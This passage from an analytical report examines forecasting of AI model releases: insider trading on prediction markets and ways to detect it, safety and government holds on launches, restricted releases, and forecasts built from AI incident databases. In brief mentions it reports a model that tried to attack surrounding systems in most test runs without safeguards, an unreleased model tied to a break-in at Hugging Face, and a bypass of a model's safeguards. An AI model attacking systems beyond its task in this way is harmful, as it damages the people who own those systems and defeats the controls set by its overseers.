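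Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case on 2 September. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), again quoting Wired, reports that they did not flatly deny that he had made money from internal information. Their main argument is that the bets were not "swaps", the kind of financial contract that the prosecutors' commodities charge depends on. If they were, the lawyers say, a charity raffle would be a swap too. They add that the United States has no authority over a foreigner who bet on a foreign platform, and that the rankings had no commercial value to Google. On this last point, the complaint alleges that early disclosure could have reduced Google's user engagement, press interest and advertising revenue, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge*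 (2026).

The motion appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. The closest guide to how the court might rule is the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army sergeant accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. On 26 October a judge in the same district court refused to dismiss that case. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge applied the law against trading on misappropriated information to commodity contracts, but left whether the bets were swaps to be decided at trial. *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If Other Wagers Relevant* (Brush, 2026) reports that the trial had not begun by 1 December, when the judge was still considering what evidence to allow.

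The judge also held that military secrets can count as property under the wire fraud law. That ruling may not help Spagnuolo's prosecutors, because an appeals court has ruled that a company's confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. A release date would probably meet this requirement more easily than a search ranking, since a rival could time its own launch around it.

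### Detecting informed trading

Prosecutors can compare when an employee opened a file with when he traded. Researchers usually have only the trades, and they have tried three ways to detect informed trading in them.

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They gave each combination of a wallet and a market a score based on five signals:

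- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how shortly before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction.

Scoring each market separately makes sense because an OpenAI employee may know a launch date but nothing about an election. The screen flagged 210,718 combinations, which won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in abnormal profit, or about $680 each. In a permutation test, which compares the real results with randomly shuffled ones, the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance. However, profitability was one of the screen's five signals, so selecting on it probably explains some of the high win rate.

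Mitts and Ofir say the $143 million is almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen ignored sales and positions below $500 and would miss anyone who deliberately kept their bets small. But it could also overstate insider trading. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says many cases of informed trading involve people who built detailed models of the 2024 US election. He counts the results of such models as nonpublic information, but producing them is research and breaks no duty to anyone.

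Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School and colleagues looked instead for accounts that win too consistently for luck to explain. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method, sign-randomization. For each account, the researchers kept the events, sizes, prices and times of all its trades, but chose at random whether it had bought or sold. They switched all trades on the same event together, so several bets on one election counted as one decision. They repeated this 10,000 times and classed an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

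Suppose an account makes equal bets at even odds on ten events. An account choosing at random would win at least eight of them 5.5% of the time and at least nine 1.1% of the time, so the account must win at least nine to count as skilled. An account that bets on only one launch cannot count as skilled even if it wins, because a random choice would win half the time.

Of 1.72 million accounts active between 2023 and 2025, 3.14% passed a test of trading skill. That share alone is weak evidence of skill, because up to 5% of traders could pass by luck. The stronger evidence is that 44% of the accounts classed as skilled on one set of events passed again on another, compared with about 10% of mutual-fund managers in similar studies. The skilled accounts' trades also predicted later price changes and final outcomes. But the test can't distinguish insiders from traders who do careful research.

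The team used a separate rule to look for people who trade on one secret and leave. It flagged 1,950 newly opened accounts that bet on a single event and then went quiet. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* that these accounts moved prices faster, but only in isolated markets. Nechepurenko points out that the rule's precision is unknown, because the team did not test it against a list of confirmed insiders.

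Nechepurenko's own method measures markets instead of traders. It asks how much of a price's total move happened before the news became public:

share = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines a contract on US forces entering Iran by 30 April 2026. The contract opened at 25 cents, stood at 33.5 cents just before the first reports, and eventually resolved Yes, paying a dollar. About 11% of the total rise (8.5 of 75 cents) therefore came before the reports. Even that small rise can't be read as a sign that traders knew what would happen, because the price fell to almost zero after the operation, when traders doubted that it met the contract's wording.

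The method rarely gives a usable result. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) could compute the share for only 88 of 12,708 markets in categories where insiders seemed likely. The method needs the time of the news, but a contract that resolves No has no event to time, and wording such as "strike" or "custody" often leaves it unclear which moment counts. Only 12 of the 88 results were robust, meaning that the share neither changed sign nor moved by more than 0.3 when the assumed time of the news shifted. Of 32 markets linked to publicly documented insider cases, the method could score just one, and only about 1% of that market's price move came before the news.

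Release contracts may suit this method better, because a launch usually has a clear time. But a high share wouldn't prove insider trading. For example, 81% of the GPT-5.5 contract's remaining price move came in a jump after the public leak from Codex.

### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Astral Codex Ten argues that insiders are bad for other traders but good for people who want information. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, made a similar argument in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, praising the exchange because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

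A simplified version of a standard model in finance shows how this works. Suppose a launch by Friday has a 50% chance of happening, and one order in ten comes from an employee who knows whether it will. The other nine are split evenly between buying and selling. Then 55% of orders will be to buy if the launch is coming, and 45% if it isn't. A firm that offers prices to everyone can't tell who is behind an order, but a buy order is evidence that the launch is coming. The firm should put the chance of a launch at 55% after one buy order, or 45% after one sell order. As more orders arrive, the estimate tends to move closer to the truth.

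The evidence that informed traders set prices is fairly good. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) finds strong support for a related model in data from real markets, and adds that the organiser doesn't need to know who holds the information. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, writes that roughly 3% of accounts, those with persistent profits, generate most of the price discovery. Most traders supply the bulk of the volume but don't improve accuracy, and their losses pay the informed minority. This supports the claim about informed traders in general, but it is little evidence about insiders because the 3% could be mostly researchers.

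In the same model, insiders cost ordinary traders money. To avoid losing money to the employee, the firm has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45, so an ordinary trader who buys and immediately sells loses 10 cents. If employees placed four orders in ten, the gap would be 40 cents. Critics of insider trading expect such losses to drive ordinary traders away. Dubach quotes the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who says prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function", and compares the problem to a market for used cars in which buyers stop trusting sellers.

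Defenders can reply that customers are still trading after months of publicity about insiders. Columbia Law School puts global trading on prediction markets at about $24 billion in April 2026. But much of that money goes on sports, which Astral Codex Ten put at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume, and people betting on sports have little reason to worry about insiders at OpenAI. Markets on model releases are much smaller, so a few employees could account for a large share of the orders. The critics' argument is therefore more convincing for these markets than for prediction markets as a whole.

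Another objection is that insiders use their employer's information without permission. Dubach credits the financial columnist Matt Levine with the view that insider trading is a matter of theft rather than fairness, since traders are supposed to look for information that others lack. Somebody who overhears a launch date in a restaurant has usually broken no promise and may be free to trade on it.

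A breach of duty doesn't make a price less accurate, so someone who only wants a forecast might not object to it. But employees can also influence the events they bet on. An engineer who had bet on a delay could cause one, for example by reporting a fault late, and the price would then look like an accurate forecast.

Manipulators can also imitate insiders. If people copy any large bet from a new wallet, someone without inside knowledge can open one, buy 1,000 shares at 20 cents, wait for the copiers to push the price to 35 cents and sell for a profit of $150. The price would have nearly doubled without any news. This scheme is hypothetical, but such copiers do exist. Dubach mentions a bot that reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 by copying suspected insiders before the Venezuelan president's capture.

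People who know that a price is false can profit by correcting it, but only if they are watching the market and have money ready. In a contract with $66 of offers near the price, a false price might last for days.

Trades by insiders seem to help with forecasting release dates, but not reliably. The suspicious bets on GPT-5.2 and the browser came within about a week of the launch, so they give little time to prepare. On other launches, inside knowledge had no obvious effect on the price. About a week before GPT-5.6 came out, the contract on the correct date cost 13 cents, so an employee who was sure of the date could have multiplied their money more than sevenfold. OpenAI may not have settled on the date by then, or employees may have decided that the bet wasn't worth the risk. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made a little over $3,000 each on average, which is a small sum to risk a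 job at OpenAI for.

A flat price therefore isn't good evidence that no launch is coming. Watching individual wallets may not help much either, since Fan and colleagues found that in geopolitical markets, no group's trades improved on a forecast based on current prices.

### Company bans and internal markets

OpenAI changed its policy to explicitly ban betting on confidential information before it dismissed the employee. Few other organisations had done so by March 2026, when *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported what Semafor found when it asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds about their rules. After the Google charges, Debevoise advised companies to name prediction markets in their policies and to define confidential information broadly enough to cover product launches and cybersecurity incidents.

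A ban is easier to enforce on Kalshi, which checks its customers' identities, than on Polymarket's international exchange, where Dubach reports that people can trade from a wallet without giving a name. Kalshi has also added a service that lets employers monitor their staff's trades, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*. If the bans work, prices in release markets will lose any information that employees' trades added, and forecasters will depend more on public traces and past release dates.

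A company can legally collect its employees' forecasts by running an internal market. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* observes that companies often limit such markets to insiders. It argues that a small market may perform better than a large one if it keeps out people who trade for reasons unrelated to information. In a public market, informed traders profit from those people's losses, so a company that keeps those people out has to reward informed traders with prizes instead.

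Internal markets have an encouraging record. In 2015 Zitzewitz and another economist, Bo Cowgill, published a study of the markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than forecasts by the companies' own experts. Google's employees tended to be too optimistic about Google, although such errors generally shrank over time. In a market on launch dates, that optimism would make an on-time release look too likely.

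Outsiders gain nothing from an internal market unless the company publishes its prices, and an AI developer has good reason not to, because the prices would reveal its plans to competitors. An internal market also creates new confidential information, since any employee who sees an internal forecast that differs from Polymarket's could trade on the difference.

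## Delays, safety holds and government holds

Even an employee who knows the planned launch date can lose a bet on it, because plans change. A model may be late because it isn't finished, because its developer found a risk in testing, or because a government intervened. A contract on a release date pays the same in each case, so its price can't show which cause traders are worried about, but the three causes have different public signs beforehand. There are dated forecasts to compare with the outcome for only a few delays, and the ones below, all from 2026, are too few to support general rules.

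### Ordinary slippage: DeepSeek V4

In January, insiders said DeepSeek would release V4 around the Lunar New Year holiday on 17 February. Jordamøn points out that DeepSeek had also launched R1, the model that made it famous, during a major holiday. The company itself gave no date. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that it released V4 as a preview on 24 April, which was 66 days after the holiday.

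Journalists and traders named at least two more launch windows in between. Comments on Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?* (2026) mention press reports of a launch in the first week of March, just before China's annual political meetings, and a rumour about 9 March. Only an unconfirmed update that people called V4-Lite appeared on 9 March. Around 1 March, one trader bought at 80% because several outlets agreed on the timing. But outlets often repeat one another, so their agreement may have been little stronger evidence than a single report.

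The table compares some of the prices with a crude rule of thumb. If someone looks at a delay at a random moment and it has lasted T days, the chance that it ends within the next t days is t/(T + t). On 1 April, for example, V4 was 43 days late, so the rule gives a 14/57, or 25%, chance of release by 15 April.

| Date of price | Contract | Price | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 March | By 31 March (Manifold) | 80% | 71% |
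| 12 March | By 31 March (Polymarket) | 33.5% | 45% |
| About 15 March | By 31 March (Manifold) | 78% | 38% |
| 25 March | By 31 March (Manifold) | 10% | 14% |
| About 1 April | By 15 April (Polymarket) | 61.5% | 25% |
| About 4 April | By 7 April (Polymarket) | 3.2% | 6% |

The prices have an average Brier score of 0.29, and the rule has 0.16. This is only one delay, and every contract resolved No, so any method that gave lower probabilities would have scored better. Still, the rule lowers the chance of a launch in the next two weeks as the delay grows longer, which the traders at 78% and 61.5% apparently did not do.

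Some of the high prices were poorly supported. A trader who bet against the 78% wrote that two purchases of 200 units of play money had just pushed the price up without any news. On Polymarket, where people had staked $371,800 by 12 March, the price for the same deadline was less than half as high. PolyPulse's *DeepSeek V4 released by March 31?* (2026) also tracked 78 wallets with profitable records and found they leaned towards No. Manifold's rule counted an announcement as well as a release, which justifies a somewhat higher price there, but probably not 78%.

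The early April prices are harder to explain. Together, they implied a more than 50% chance that V4 would be released between 8 and 15 April, but it came out nine days after that period ended. The commentary in *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?* relies on the gap between DeepSeek's earlier releases, V2 and V3, which came out about seven months apart in 2024. By April 2026 V3 was sixteen months old, so DeepSeek had long since stopped following that schedule.

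It's still unclear why V4 was late. Manifold's traders mention reports that DeepSeek's chief executive was unhappy with the results and that training on Huawei's chips was unstable. Jordamøn suggests that DeepSeek may have hesitated because rivals had released stronger models in the meantime. V4 counts as ordinary slippage here mainly because no safety finding or government order is known.

### The safety hold on Astra

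On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities first published in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when told only the general goal.

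OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring the model in training as well as in use. A few days earlier, at the Black Hat security conference, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. A listener could have guessed that releases would slip, but the remark as reported didn't name a model.

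Polymarket had contracts on whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September and, from mid-August, by 15 September. The 30 September contract traded at about 78% in July. Shortly after the announcement, it traded at 72% and the 15 September contract at 59%. Those two August prices implied a 13% chance of a release in the second half of September and a 28% chance of one in October or later. If GPT-6 was not out by 15 September, the implied chance of a release in the next fifteen days was therefore 13/41, or 32%.

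OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the hold. The company said that a limited set of organisations would get it that day and paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Notebookcheck reports that the rollout reached Plus, a paid plan open to anyone, a day later. That seems to have met Polymarket's public access requirement well before either deadline.

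| Date of price | Deadline | Price | Squared error | Log penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 30 September | 57% | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| July | 30 September | 78% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Mid-August | 30 September | 72% | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 15 August | 15 September | 21% | 0.62 | 2.25 |
| Some days later | 15 September | 59% | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The 21% comes from Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?*, which shows a contract with $10.64 of trading and a gap of 20 cents between bid and ask. Subtracting it from the 72% gave a 51% chance of a launch in the second half of September, making that the most likely time. A few days later the same calculation gave 13%. The other prices were above 50% for events that happened and below 50% for events that didn't. The 32% can't be scored because GPT-6 was already out by the 15th.

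Traders were slightly less confident after the hold, and slightly less accurate, but the price should have fallen anyway if they had considered a launch equally likely on every day. If the 78% dates from 15 July, the same daily chance would give about a 60% chance of a launch by the end of September after another month without one. The price was 72%, so the announcement may have reassured traders as much as it worried them, since it confirmed that OpenAI had a strong new model far enough along to test. Or they may have expected a September launch all along, in which case the lack of a launch in August gave them no reason to change their forecast. They also had to guess the model's name, since OpenAI was calling it only Astra and the contract required GPT-6 or a recognised successor to GPT-5.

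### What a developer's risk statement is worth

OpenAI's August statement was an unusually good leading indicator because it was first-hand and early. Outsiders had no way to test Astra themselves. OpenAI says it reached its conclusion the night before it published the statement, whereas most signs of a launch come from servers and apps that a company sets up only when the model is nearly ready.

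A statement that a model has reached the Critical level does not necessarily mean that its release will be delayed. On 7 August, four weeks before Astra's public release, OpenAI said only that the model might be at that level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra did meet the threshold, and OpenAI launched it two days later. A forecaster who treated "Critical" as a warning of delay would have become more pessimistic just before the launch. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at this level needs stronger safeguards, but OpenAI can still release it once it judges those safeguards sufficient.

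The better signs that the hold was ending concerned the safeguards. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Either fact would have helped a forecaster in late August, but OpenAI did not publish them until 1 September, in the statement that promised a release "soon".

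The company controls this signal because it chooses the tests, judges the results, decides when to announce them and can change the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework during the hold because much of it was written when the dangers were theoretical. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training models that became too capable for it to control, arguing that a pause by one developer while others continued could make the world less safe. After that, forecasters could no longer rely on the commitment to predict pauses.

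Financial incentives could bias these statements in either direction. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too risky. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is. But OpenAI lost training time by pausing, and a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay. The claim that there was a hold looks solid, but it was much less clear how long the hold would last or whether OpenAI would have launched Astra sooner without it.

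### Government holds

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching the models off for everybody. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

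It's unclear whether anyone had put a probability on such an order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls in this way, so there were no earlier cases to provide a base rate. The rule of succession still gives a rough estimate. Anthropic had made ten public launches from February 2025 to May 2026, and the government had not withdrawn any of them, which gives (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%. Using a hundred launches across all developers would instead give about 1%. Both estimates are weakly supported, but they are better than assuming a probability of zero.

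The release contracts couldn't have reflected Fable 5's withdrawal because the model had already come out. A business that depended on it needed a forecast on a different question, such as whether Fable 5 would stay available without interruption until the end of the month.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. A sign that it might end came on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

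OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better test of forecasts, because people were betting on its release throughout. Around 10 June, Polymarket's price for a public release by 30 June was 93.5%, according to *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?*, a page that tracked the contract. There was already a public reason to doubt that date, because President Trump had signed an order in early June that asked companies to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. A review that began after the order would have lasted into July. But the high price was a reasonable mistake before 12 June, because the order was voluntary, OpenAI might have submitted the model earlier, and Anthropic had just launched Fable 5 without visible trouble.

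By 23 June, the day before Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the restriction, traders seem to have changed their minds. In Polymarket's list of exact dates, the contracts for the rest of June added up to about 42%, or about 14% after scaling all the prices to total 100%. Trading was very thin, so neither number is very reliable, but both are far below 93.5%. Traders may have learned from Anthropic's experience that the government was willing to intervene, or they may simply have noticed that June was nearly over, and the prices don't show which.

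Altman gave the best forecast of the actual date. In a memo on Thursday 25 June, he told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security Concerns*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, exactly two weeks after the memo. A week before the release, traders gave that date little chance. Altman had only expressed a hope, and he was still negotiating with the officials who would decide.

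### Restricted releases

On 26 June, only about 20 approved organisations could use GPT-5.6, so it was neither released nor delayed in the usual sense. Restricted releases like this happened repeatedly in 2026 and took several forms.

| Model | Who got it first | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Selected organisations | Fable 5, a model of the same class, 63 days later |
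| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | Approved organisations | Fable 5, with stricter limits, the same day |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 approved organisations | The same model 13 days later |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | A small group of testers, for the advanced cyber features | The model without those features, within days |

A yes-or-no question represents all of these cases poorly. A contract on public release resolves No for the Mythos Preview, just as it would if Anthropic had cancelled the model, although the difference might have mattered greatly to dozens of security teams. The same contract resolves Yes for Astra, even though the features that caused the hold stayed restricted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that restriction two days before the launch.

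Forecasters could instead give separate probabilities for a public release, a restricted release and no release by the deadline. Suppose two people each gave GPT-5.6 a 60% chance of a public release by 30 June. The first gave 35% to a restricted release and 5% to no release, and the second gave the reverse. On a yes-or-no contract, both have a Brier score of 0.36. Adding the squared errors over all three outcomes, as Brier originally did, gives scores of 0.79 and 1.39. Lower is better, so the first person is rewarded for giving the restricted release a higher probability. The question would also need a rule for partly public models like Astra.

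Private warnings to governments may signal a restricted release. In late March 2026, NDTV relayed a report that Anthropic had privately warned US officials about the hacking abilities of Mythos, and the restricted preview followed in April. The leaked draft about the model was also public by then, so a forecaster had reason to expect something other than a normal launch. But one case doesn't show how often such warnings lead to restrictions, and most warnings presumably never reach the press.

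### Models that staff think are too powerful

The broadest sign of a future hold came on 24 November 2026, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to keep new models for internal use or stop training them.

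Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and the companies' replies partly support it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. But the story gives no names, dates or number of employees who disagree. People who want a slowdown also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are content.

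In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic still launched five public models in the next three months. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in. Because developers already withhold some models, one more unreleased model would be weak evidence that the November report had predictive value.

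A fair test needs to be stricter and written down in advance. One version would count the signal as right if, by the end of May 2027, either company withholds its next flagship from the public and gives safety as the reason. A long delay alone wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's longest gap between flagships since May 2025 was 111 days, and a wait beyond 28 February 2027 would exceed that, but schedule slippage or a government order could also cause such a delay.

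The test also needs a rule for cases where a company offers only limited access to the model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one option under discussion, giving outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. That would fit the employees' concerns much better than an ordinary launch, and should probably count as a restricted release, scored separately from a full hold.

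If the next flagship gets an ordinary public launch, the forecast will be wrong, but the employees could still be right about the danger. Some of them told Mills they feared executives would put profit first. If the company launched a model over its staff's objections, the only way to judge their warning would be by what the model did afterwards.

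## Statistical forecasts from incident databases

Much of what outsiders know about how AI models behave after launch comes from databases of publicly reported incidents. A forecaster can fit a curve to a database's yearly totals and extend it to predict how many incidents the database will record. That number can differ greatly from how many incidents will happen.

### What the databases count

Statistical forecasts of AI incidents usually use data from the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news story, about harm or near harm from an AI system. Human editors review it and open a new numbered incident or attach it to an existing one. McGregor (2026) gave the number of reports by May in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. The number of incidents is much smaller, since one event can produce many reports. The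 database has no fixed definition of an incident, and its editors decide what counts under a set of rules that grows over time.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect news articles and group them into events. It had listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026. In one month early that year it recorded 435, more than the 362 that the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports these last two figures, which it takes from Stanford's AI Index.

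MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk, cause and severity, so it isn't an independent count. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two human experts rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even a careful count of "severe" incidents depends heavily on who does the rating.

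A plain count avoids that problem by treating all incidents as equal. A scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy adds one to the 2026 total, and so does the break-in at Hugging Face. One entry can also describe many harms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025 that covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

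### Incidents and attention

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three things. As a formula,

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

If people use a system 100 million times a year, one use in a million causes harm, and one harm in ten reaches the database, the database records 10 incidents. If it records 20 the next year, the rate of harm per use, the number of uses or the share of harms that journalists cover may have doubled. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

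Self-driving cars are a rare case where an incident database can be checked against better records, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and it rose to no more than 0.20 when one series was shifted by up to six months. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose because the press covered the suspension.

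Anyone who had used the database to track the safety of self-driving cars would have been misled, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the database covers the whole world and includes events other than collisions.

Editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton (2026), the database's lead editor, describes in *AI Incident Roundup* seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then searching the local press for earlier cases. The database now has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, but Atherton warns against treating it as a measure of how often such incidents happen there.

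The editors' time may also limit how many incidents they add. They added 101 from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's roundup for those months, then 108 and 109 in the next two three-month periods, and 148 from May to July 2026. The supply of incidents is unlikely to have stayed that steady over the first nine months.

### The AI Incident Forecasting model

In November 2025, a model called AI Incident Forecasting won first place among more than 35 entries in a hackathon run by the AI safety organisations Apart Research and BlueDot Impact. The model used the AI Incident Database and MIT's risk categories to forecast yearly incident totals up to 2030.

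They began with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In simplified form, the expected number of incidents λ in year t is

log λ(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − 2021).

Until 2021 the last term is zero, and the expected total grows by the same percentage every year. After 2021, c changes that percentage, bending the curve. The developers added the bend because recorded incidents had begun to rise faster around then. They also gave recent years more weight and allowed the curve a little flexibility. The fitted model forecasts 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, or growth of about 44% a year after 2025.

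A separate model, a multinomial logistic regression, splits each total among seven types of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use. It gives each type a score that changes over time and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of type k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all types.

The forecasters gave extra weight to incident types that had recently risen sharply. They then blended the results with long-run averages and an equal split among the seven types, so the forecast wouldn't depend too heavily on a single year.

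Finally, they ran many simulations to estimate the uncertainty. If incidents happened independently, as in a pure Poisson model, a forecast of 1,902 would have a 90% range of only about 1,830 to 1,970. Real counts vary more, so they drew different growth rates, added extra variation to the counts and shuffled the shares. The middle 90% of the simulated totals for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500.

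### How good was the backtest?

The model's developers tested it on each year from 2022 to 2024 by fitting it only to data from earlier years and comparing its forecast with the recorded total. They did the same for a naive rule, which scales the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Naive rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
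| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average error | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model has the lower average error, but the naive rule was closer in two of the three years. The model's whole advantage comes from 2024, when the naive rule had a large error because a three-year average lags behind fast growth. Another simple rule, repeating the previous year's growth rate, would have done almost as well as the model that year. Incidents grew by 52% in 2023, and the same growth again gives 227 for 2024, an error of 12. For 2025, this rule gives 310, close to the model's 302. Three years of data therefore can't show that the regression forecasts better than simple rules.

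The test was also easier than real forecasting because the developers chose the bend at 2021 after seeing the later totals. They also seem to have used the 2025 version of the database, to which editors had added many incidents that a forecaster in January 2023, for example, could not have counted.

The uncertainty ranges are even less well tested. The developers adjusted the width of their 90% ranges until all three recorded totals fell inside. With a slightly narrower setting, the 2023 total fell outside. The fit to those years therefore shows only that the adjustment worked. Even without adjustment, three out of three would be weak evidence, because ranges that contain the true total only half the time would still contain all three one time in eight.

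The 2030 range of 1,250 to 2,500 implies average growth of 33% to 53% a year from the model's own figure for 2025. If growth slowed to 30% a year, the total would be about 1,120, below the range. The model can't predict a fall because a final step in the calculation removes any dip, so it is a poor tool for judging whether safety measures are working.

The headline forecast was a 6- to 11-fold increase in incidents by 2030. The model's developers calculated this by dividing both ends of the range by 215, which is the 2025 figure in their text but the 2024 total in their table. Dividing by the model's forecast of 302 for 2025 gives an increase of about 4 to 8 times. To reach 1,902 incidents in a year, the database's editors would also have to add about 475 every three months, more than three times as many as they added from May to July 2026.

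### The forecast for 2025

The count for 2025 has kept growing since the year ended. It was 346 in January 2026, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*, and 362 in the AI Index that April. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup for May to July, 41 happened in 2025. The total was therefore at least 403 by the end of July, a third higher than the forecast of 302.

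This miss is bigger than it looks because the forecast came out when the year was nearly over. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The forecast's developers adjusted for the unfinished year by scaling up the count so far according to the share of a normal year's total that falls in those months. That corrects for November and December but not for incidents that editors add late, such as a March incident added the following June.

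Part of the gap may come from a difference in the data. The model's total for 2024 is 215, compared with 233 in the AI Index. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the database's counts for past years keep changing. These revisions probably don't explain the model's lower total, because they usually add incidents and the model used the later data. The model's developers may have lost some incidents when they matched the database to MIT's labels. If the same proportion is missing for 2025, the comparable total is about 372 instead of 403, which is still higher than the forecast.

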